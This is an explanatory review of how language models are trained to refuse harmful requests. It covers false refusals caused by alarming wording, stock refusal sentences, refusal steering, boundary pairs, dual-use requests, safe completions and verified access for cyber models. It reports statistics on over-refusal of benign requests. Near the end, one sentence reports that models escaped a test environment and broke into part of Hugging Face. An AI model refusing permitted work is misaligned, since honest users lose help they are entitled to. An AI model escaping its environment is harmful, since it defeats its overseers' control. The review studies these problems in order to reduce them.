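Exaggeration had no real effect when the students knew from the start that the tones differed in length. It helped a great deal when they had to discover which feature mattered, but the benefit disappeared when the experimenters told them. The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. Exaggeration seems to have worked by drawing attention to the right feature.

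Pashler and Mozer describe a mathematical account of this by Khan, Zhu and Mutlu. An ideal learner starts with many hypotheses about which feature matters and where the dividing line falls, and discards those that an example contradicts. Extreme examples rule out few hypotheses about the relevant feature, but if the other features vary at random, the same examples soon rule out most hypotheses about those features. Once only the relevant feature is left, examples close to the dividing line are the most useful, so the best order runs from extreme to close, as in fading.

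The argument depends on the irrelevant features varying at random. In obvious harmful requests, they often don't.

### Four requests

Alarming wording and harmful purpose usually go together, but they can come apart.

| | Harmful purpose | Benign purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | How do I kill my neighbour and get away with it? | How do I kill a program that has frozen? |
| Neutral wording | How do I get onto my neighbour's wifi without her knowing? | How do I get onto my own wifi from the garden? |

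Suppose a developer trains a model only on the obvious cases, the question about killing a neighbour and the one about the user's own wifi. A model that refuses whenever it sees an alarming word gets both right. But it would refuse to help with the frozen program and would explain how to get onto the neighbour's wifi.

A simple calculation shows why a model might learn this rule. Let w be +1 for alarming wording and −1 for neutral wording, and let h be +1 for a harmful purpose and −1 for a benign one. Suppose that wording is easier to detect, so its signal inside the model is three times as strong. The score for refusing is

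z = 3aw + bh

and the probability of refusing is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the weights a and b, which both start at zero.

In the obvious cases w and h always agree, so every training step that raises b raises a by three times as much. Wording therefore contributes nine times as much to the score as purpose. When the question about killing a neighbour reaches a score of 5, wording accounts for 4.5 and purpose for 0.5.

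| Request | Score | Chance of refusal | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill my neighbour | 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 | 99.3% | Refuse |
| Get onto my own wifi | −4.5 − 0.5 = −5 | 0.7% | Answer |
| Kill a frozen program | 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 | 98.2% | Answer |
| Get onto my neighbour's wifi | −4.5 + 0.5 = −4 | 1.8% | Refuse |

The model is right more than 99 per cent of the time on the kinds of request it trained on and less than 2 per cent of the time on the other two kinds. More training on the obvious cases would barely help, because the predicted probability is now only 0.7 percentage points from the target, and the small updates that remain would still strengthen the wording cue more than the other cue. This is much like blocking, in which one cue already predicts the right answer and so leaves little error from which to learn the other.

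If the developer adds the two crossed requests, each has a gap of 98.2 points, so it changes the weights almost 150 times as much as an obvious request does. Both lower the weight on wording and raise the weight on purpose.

The factor of three is invented, and a real model can use far more than two features. But the problem arises whenever a misleading cue is easier to detect than the purpose of a request and predicts the same response throughout training. Training that moves from obvious cases to close ones may therefore teach the wrong rule first.

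Doran and Holland's results suggest starting instead with pairs of requests that have nearly the same wording but very different purposes. One request might ask how to get onto a neighbour's wifi to steal her bank details, and the other might ask how to get onto her wifi with the password she has just texted. Later pairs would state the purpose less bluntly. The trainer would have to stop while the text still revealed the purpose, because requests that don't reveal it are a separate problem. Nobody appears to have tested this schedule.

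A trainer could also copy the test circles by periodically checking the model on crossed requests without training on them. The model does not have to write any harmful answers if the trainer measures only the probability that it opens with a refusal.

### The stock refusal sentence

The form of the reply can also encourage a model to rely on wording. Most example refusals open with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", then give reasons. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on the two parts separately.

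They trained four pretrained models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. The harmful requests stayed the same across conditions, while another model edited the replies into different forms. The table shows how often two of the trained models answered the benign requests in XSTest and the harmful ones in MaliciousInstruct.

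| Replies to harmful requests in training | Llama-3.1-8B, benign | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Mistral-7B, benign | Mistral-7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reasons only, in general terms | 66% | 2% | 69% | 3% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

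Removing the stock sentence from the usual format raised the share of benign requests that Llama answered from 39 to 71 per cent. Both models also answered a few more of the harmful requests. On four tougher collections, which included jailbreaks, harmful answers were about as common with the stock sentence as without it. Llama's average was 21 per cent with the sentence and 20 per cent without it.

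A likely explanation is that a model can predict "Sorry" from any cue that marks harmful requests, such as an alarming word. To predict a reply that begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal", it has to use what the user is actually asking for. This would also explain why reasons that named the act worked better than general ones.

Kim and Kim looked for the cues directly by removing words from a request and measuring how the model's uncertainty about its first word changed. They classified the influential words by hand for 79 XSTest prompts. These words were alarming or irrelevant in 72 cases for the Llama model trained with the stock sentence, compared with one case for the model trained on reasons alone.

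In another experiment, they trained five models on reasons and added the stock sentence only when the request contained a particular word. The model that had seen the sentence with "shoot" answered 72 per cent of benign requests containing that word, compared with 88 per cent for the model trained on reasons alone. For "money", the share fell from 60 to 36 per cent, but it also fell to 42 per cent in the models that had seen the sentence with other words, so the word explains only part of the drop. For "kill", the share fell by 6 points, which is three requests out of 50.

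A fixed opening seems to increase false refusals even if it has nothing to do with refusing. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons, Llama answered only 44 per cent of the XSTest requests. When they replaced the single stock refusal sentence with 15 differently worded ones, it answered 55 per cent. Moving the stock sentence to the end of the reply raised the figure to 60 per cent. The same effect might be one reason why DeRTa, with its repeated "sorry", increased false refusals so much, but this is untested.

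Leaving out the stock sentence helped even without fine-tuning. When Kim and Kim put a few example replies in the pretrained Llama's prompt, the model answered 52 per cent of the XSTest requests if the examples included the stock sentence and 81 per cent if they gave only reasons.

### Turning refusal up

A model can also refuse more harmful requests by becoming more likely to refuse any request. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) showed in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that this easily happens when researchers alter a model's internal activity.

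Researchers took 11 categories of request that a model might decline, including hate speech, questions with missing information, and requests that treat the model as a person. For each category, they averaged the model's internal activity on those requests and subtracted its average activity on benign ones, which gave a direction in the model's space of internal activity. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlapped only partly.

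The researchers then added each direction to the activity of three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unaltered model handled half of each kind correctly. Every direction increased both correct and false refusals. With the hate-speech direction, for example, Gemma-2-9B refused all 200 prompts.

Accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent, but at the strengths reported the models refused nearly everything, which gives 50 per cent on a balanced test whatever the direction. The parallel rise at weaker strengths is therefore better evidence. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused. One direction made them stress that they were not human, while others produced moral judgements or warnings about the law.

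Subtracting the direction for safety refusals reduced false refusals almost to zero, but the models also stopped refusing many harmful requests.

Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score and refuses if the score is above zero. Scores average +1 for harmful requests and −1 for benign ones, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1.

| Change | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
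|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% |
| Add 1 to every score | 98% | 50% |
| Move the averages to +2 and −2 | 98% | 2% |

Training that only penalises harmful answers gives the same credit for both changes, so it has no reason to separate the scores.

Steering adds the same amount to every request by design, but training can treat requests differently, so Joad and colleagues' results do not show that training must behave this way. Other experiments suggest that it can. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained in separate stages to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions whose answers they did not know. When the safety stage came first, the models refused harmful requests reliably but lost much of their general ability and got fewer factual questions right. The opposite order largely avoided these losses. This is slight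 evidence against introducing refusal training early, though both stages came after pretraining.

### Training on boundary pairs

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's refusals spread when it is trained only on harmful requests, then tried to limit that spread. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics.

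Training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate for manipulative requests from 9.5 to 84.8 per cent. On three general collections of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 26.3 to 0.1 per cent. But false refusals on XSTest rose from 2 to 74 per cent. Much of the apparent gain in safety may therefore have come from refusing indiscriminately.

The researchers then generated boundary pairs from the harmful requests. In one pair, the benign request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement of the policy was malicious. The training data already contained the harmful requests, so the researchers could add only the benign ones, about 5,000 in total.

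On 1,539 new test pairs, the model's false refusals of the benign halves fell from 32.9 to 4.2 per cent, while its refusals of the harmful halves fell from 91.9 to 87.7 per cent. That means it wrongly refused 443 fewer benign requests but failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones.

That exchange is worthwhile if fewer than about 41 per cent of requests near the boundary are harmful. This threshold is based on the earlier penalties of 10 points for a harmful answer and 1 for a false refusal, and counts every missed refusal as a harmful answer.

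Adding benign halves also reduced false refusals in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from 82.0 to 28.7 per cent on the new pairs. However, false refusals on XSTest hardly changed for either model in that comparison. The political pairs taught the models to tell harmful political requests from benign ones, but did little for requests about killing computer programs.

López-Ávila and colleagues built a separate set of 11,955 benign requests that look alarming. It covers 18 types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violent verbs applied to objects, historical atrocities and satire. Adding the set to the refusal data sharply cut false refusals on XSTest. The effect on safety is less clear, because the paper reports fewer unsafe answers in its text but more in a figure caption.

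When the researchers replaced benign answers written by other models with the model's own, false refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2 to 5.2 per cent, but unsafe answers rose modestly. The researchers had also checked the two sets of answers differently, so the change is not purely an effect of who wrote them.

The boundary pairs may contain a misleading cue of their own. In both examples printed in the paper, the benign half is a question and the harmful half is an instruction to argue for something. A model could learn to tell these apart by grammar rather than by whether they involve manipulation. The same generator produced the test pairs, so the test would probably not expose this shortcut. The remedy is to cross the features again by adding questions that seek help with manipulation and instructions to write neutral summaries.

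### Teaching the pairs without harmful answers

A developer can teach boundary pairs without harmful answers by having the model imitate a good reply to each half.

López-Ávila and colleagues came close to doing this. They instructed the model to refuse and collected its replies. They kept the replies that a classifier recognised as refusals, then trained the model on them without the instruction, much as in deliberative alignment. For benign requests, the loss was a Kullback–Leibler divergence that kept the model close to its original behaviour. The model therefore wrote no answers during training, and harmful text could have entered the data only if the classifier had mistaken it for a refusal.

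Preparing the data did involve errors, though. After one attempt per request, 8,009 requests (19.9 per cent) had no refusal that the classifier accepted. Some of the rejected replies may have been harmful answers, which the researchers discarded. They tried again, with firmer instructions where necessary, and reduced the number of requests without an accepted refusal to 79. Retrying kept difficult requests in the training data that a single round of filtering would have removed.

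Kim and Kim avoided even this problem by using existing safe replies, but their training data contained no boundary pairs. A developer could combine the two approaches by giving the harmful half of each pair a prewritten reply that explains what is wrong with that particular request. The model would then write no harmful answers at any stage.

Neither group introduced close pairs gradually. López-Ávila and colleagues mixed clear and borderline pairs. Kumar and colleagues did move from easy to hard in their preference training, but they used harmful answers and no benign partners. An experiment on errorless refusal training would need to start with pairs that have similar wording but very different purposes, and narrow the difference in purpose as the model learned.

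## When the wording cannot show whether a request is harmful

Researchers call a request dual-use when the same answer can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. Someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to repair the code or attack a system that runs it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this request to explain why restrictions on harmful use also get in the way of honest work. Everyday questions can be just as ambiguous. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which pairs questions with a benign and a malicious scenario, includes one about which documents verify a person's identity, and in the malicious scenario the user plans to impersonate somebody.

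Boundary pairs differ by at least a few words, so a model can learn to tell them apart. With a dual-use request, S+ and S− can be the same text sent by two different people. Fading cannot help in that case, because it has to end with a difference the learner can detect. A pigeon could not learn when to peck a red key and when to ignore it if nothing distinguished the two situations.

### The lowest possible error rate

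Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people send exactly the same request and 30 of them would misuse the answer. A model that refuses everyone makes 970 false refusals, and one that answers everyone gives 30 harmful answers. A model could also refuse at random, with probability r. Its expected number of mistakes is

970r + 30(1 − r) = 30 + 940r

which is lowest when r is zero. Refusing at random is therefore worse than answering everyone.

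More generally, if a share q of the people sending a text would misuse the answer, the error rate is

(1 − q)r + q(1 − r)

This is a straight line in r, so its lowest point is at one end. No rule based on the text alone can have an error rate below min(q, 1 − q), however capable the model is and whatever the order of its training.

Imitation may not even reach that limit. Suppose the training data contains a refusal for each of the 30 harmful requests and an answer for each of the 970 benign ones. By the gradient formula for supervised fine-tuning, the average push on the probability of refusing, p, is proportional to p − q, where q is the share of refusals in the data, so training settles at p = q. The model would then refuse a random 3 per cent of the requests. It would turn away about 29 honest users and help about 29 of the 30 others, making 58 mistakes instead of 30. A developer would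 do better to use the same response to the text in every example.

The best choice depends on the costs. If a harmful answer costs c times as much as a false refusal, refusing everyone is better when

cq > 1 − q

With the earlier penalties of 10 and 1, the threshold is one sender in eleven, so the model should answer this request. Refusing becomes better once a harmful answer is more than about 32 times as bad as a false refusal. For a question about weapons, it could easily be far worse than that. Developers have to estimate both q and c, and the text of the request is little help with either.

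### The circle and the ellipse

Pushing a learner towards a distinction it cannot make might also damage the distinctions it has already learned. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) describes an experiment by his colleague Shenger-Krestovnikova that had this result. A dog repeatedly saw a circle of light and then got food, until it salivated at the circle. The experimenter then introduced an ellipse with the same area and brightness, twice as long as it was wide, and food never followed it. The dog soon learned to salivate only at the circle. In later stages, the experimenter made the ellipse rounder, with length-to-width ratios of 3:2, 4:3 and so on.

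At a ratio of 9:8, the dog could partly tell the shapes apart at first. Over three weeks of training it got worse, until it salivated as much to the ellipse as to the circle. The dog had been quiet until then. It began to squeal and struggle, and it bit through the tubes connected to its room. It also stopped distinguishing the circle from the original 2:1 ellipse.

The dog relearned that easy discrimination at half its original speed and gradually became calm. It then learned the finer ones faster than before. When the 9:8 ellipse was shown again, the dog responded correctly only the first time, and it lost the easier discriminations again. Pavlov doubted whether the single correct response was a real discrimination.

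The collapse happened twice, but in only one dog. Pavlov also noted that the same harmful treatment caused severe disorders in some dogs and practically none in others. He blamed a clash between excitation and inhibition in the brain, which has no obvious counterpart in a language model. But the children in Sidman and Stoddard's companion study, who began with ellipses they could not tell from a circle, also later made mistakes on easier ones, so the damage may not depend on the dog's distress.

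### Contradictory examples in model training

No one appears to have tried the equivalent experiment with refusals, but the gradient formula gives some reason for concern. When a model responds correctly to a clear request with a probability of 99.3 per cent, the gap left to correct is only 0.007. If it refuses an ambiguous request 3 per cent of the time, every example refusal leaves a gap of 0.97, almost 140 times as large. The more numerous example answers cancel the resulting updates on average, but the individual updates never shrink to zero, and they change weights that the model also uses for clear requests. With a low learning rate, this would probably cause some instability rather than a collapse like the dog's.

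*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) reports much greater damage from teaching models contradictory facts. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 new ones. When the new facts contradicted nothing, the model still got about 93 per cent of the old ones right. They then trained it on facts that contradicted the second batch, and its accuracy on the unrelated first batch fell below 60 per cent, even when they changed only 10 to 100 facts. Changing only the neurons that earlier training had used least did not prevent the damage. Models with up to 6 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

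These models are old and small, and the experiment concerned facts, not refusals. The contradictory facts also came after the originals, so the model had to replace what it had learned. If a developer instead mixes refusals and compliant answers to the same request in the training data, the model can learn an intermediate probability of refusing. The result is therefore more relevant to a developer who reverses a refusal policy than to one who trains on ambiguous requests.

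Preference training is a closer comparison. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* reports that including the most difficult pairs reduced models' win rates on general requests by 9.4 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40 per cent of pairs did not help, so wrong labels were not the main reason. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into the easy-to-hard order did not help either, so the models were probably not just forgetting the easy pairs.

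The best share of the data to train on rose from 64 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81 per cent for one with 14 billion. This suggests that many of the difficult pairs contained a real but subtle difference, which a larger model could learn. A larger model would still be unable to tell identical requests apart. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) proposes a way to make better use of ambiguous pairs, so developers may not need to discard them.

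A developer who trains a model on pairs of increasingly similar requests should keep testing it on easy ones. Pavlov's dog had already lost the easy discrimination when it was retested.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

The limit of min(q, 1 − q) applies to a model that can only answer or refuse. Models can also give partial answers. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI call these safe completions and trained GPT-5 to produce them.

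"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" illustrates the weakness of refusal training with two requests for the same electrical details, which someone could use to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave the details when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to". GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the request read like a technical exercise. It referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft questions for the supplier.

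The training begins much like deliberative alignment, except that the instructions allow three kinds of reply: a full answer, general guidance without operational details, or a refusal with reasons and alternatives. OpenAI also changed the focus of its crime policy from what the user asks for to whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For instance, a question about how car thieves work can get a broad overview, but a user who states a clear intention to cause harm should get a refusal.

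During reinforcement learning, the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative. The next table gives invented scores for replies to a dual-use request.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
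| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Whether general guidance is the best policy depends on how much it withholds and from whom. The table gives the total harm from each policy for the earlier example of 1,000 identical requests, if receiving only guidance is 0.4 times as bad for an honest user as a refusal, and guidance does 5 per cent as much harm as a full answer when someone misuses it. A false refusal counts as 1.

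| Cost of a harmful answer | Answer everyone | Refuse everyone | Give everyone guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 970 | 403 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 970 | 538 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 970 | 1,888 |

Guidance is the best of the three options only in the middle row. If the possible harm is small, guidance withholds too much from honest users, and if the possible harm is enormous, even 5 per cent of that harm is too much.

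### Results on dual-use requests

To compare the two kinds of training, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe replies were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use requests and much more helpful on malicious ones. But a bare refusal gets the lowest helpfulness score, so much of the gain on malicious requests may come from adding explanations and alternatives to refusals.

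GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 on malicious ones. These models also differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the training method.

The researchers also asked people to compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy. This matters because a grader using the same policy as the training could miss the same problems.

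| Model | Replies judged safe | Comparisons in which its reply was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

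Later evidence suggests that general guidance is less safe than it sounds. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. Its score multiplied helpfulness by safety, as OpenAI's does, but counted each reply as either safe or unsafe. The average score on dual-use requests was 0.48, and GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.63. Small changes in wording could turn a safe reply into an unsafe one.

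High-level replies that stayed on the risky topic were often unsafe, because they could still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. Replies were much safer when the model turned the request into a less risky task and gave concrete help with that, as when GPT-5 offered to draft questions for the supplier. Requests for explanations or troubleshooting also led to more unsafe replies than requests for plans or procedures, perhaps because the danger in them is less obvious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies and was also one of the models tested, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

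The finding weakens the case for guidance in the cost table. If guidance did 20 per cent as much harm as a full answer instead of 5 per cent, its total in the middle row would rise from 538 to 988, slightly more than the total for refusing everyone.

Safe-completion training is not errorless either, because the model writes its own replies during reinforcement learning. Human reviewers judged about 10 per cent of the controlled model's replies unsafe even after training, so it almost certainly wrote unsafe replies during training too.

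The reward may also push the model towards the limit of what is safe. When all the sampled replies to a request are safe, differences in helpfulness still produce a training signal. That signal reinforces the more helpful replies, which are often more detailed, until some reply contains too much detail and loses reward. A developer could avoid this by stopping after the imitation stage.

### Finding out who is asking

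Information from outside the request can help distinguish the two cases. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 people have passed an identity check, and that only 2 of them would misuse the answer, compared with 28 of the other 400. If the penalty for a harmful answer is 100, answering the verified users and refusing the others gives a total penalty of 200 + 372 = 572, against 970 for refusing everyone. If the penalty for a harmful answer is only 10, the check doesn't change the best policy, which is still to answer both groups.

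What users say about themselves is weaker evidence. The odds that someone who makes a claim would misuse the answer are

(q / (1 − q)) × P(claim | would misuse) / P(claim | would not)

Suppose 30 of 1,000 users would misuse the answer to a request. If 80 per cent of these misusers say they are security researchers, but only 20 per cent of the honest users do, then 24 of the 218 people making the claim would misuse the answer. The risk is therefore 11 per cent among people who make the claim, compared with 3 per cent among all users. Earlier messages in a conversation can be more informative, especially if the user has revealed a harmful plan, but someone who knows this can start a new conversation and leave the plan out.

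OpenAI has used identity checks for cybersecurity since February 2026. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. The checks include government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, and from 1 September individual members also needed a physical security key. There was clear demand for such a programme, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many people defending computer systems were getting frequent refusals from leading models.

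OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the external filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained separately to refuse less. On a test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, the general model complied 1.5 per cent of the time with the filters and 2.0 per cent without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied 95.0 per cent of the time.

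Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test because the general model had itself learned to refuse such requests. The test covers work meant for Daybreak Red, so it probably understates how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work. OpenAI handled the advanced requests by training a second model and controlling who could use it, so neither model had to learn to respond differently to the same text.

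The newest version, GPT-6 Cyber, came out in November 2026. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered it first to a limited number of Red customers, with more identity requirements and monitoring.

Verification does not prevent all misuse, because an approved user can still misuse a model and a thief can take over an approved account. Honest people who cannot or will not prove who they are still get refusals. OpenAI also acknowledges that it can see less about who is using its models and why when customers reach them through another company's platform or under agreements that stop it from keeping data.

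Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. CyberScoop describes an angry reaction when OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, later said that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data to prevent abuse.

An honest user's request can still lead to harm if the model goes beyond it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company therefore trained the new model to stay within the limits that researchers set.

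A developer could instead train a single model to respond to a marker that shows whether the user is verified. The model could learn to distinguish the same request with and without the marker, and the developer could introduce this pair early and gradually. This approach is untested as a form of errorless training. The marker would have to come from the developer's own system, in a form that users could not copy into their requests.
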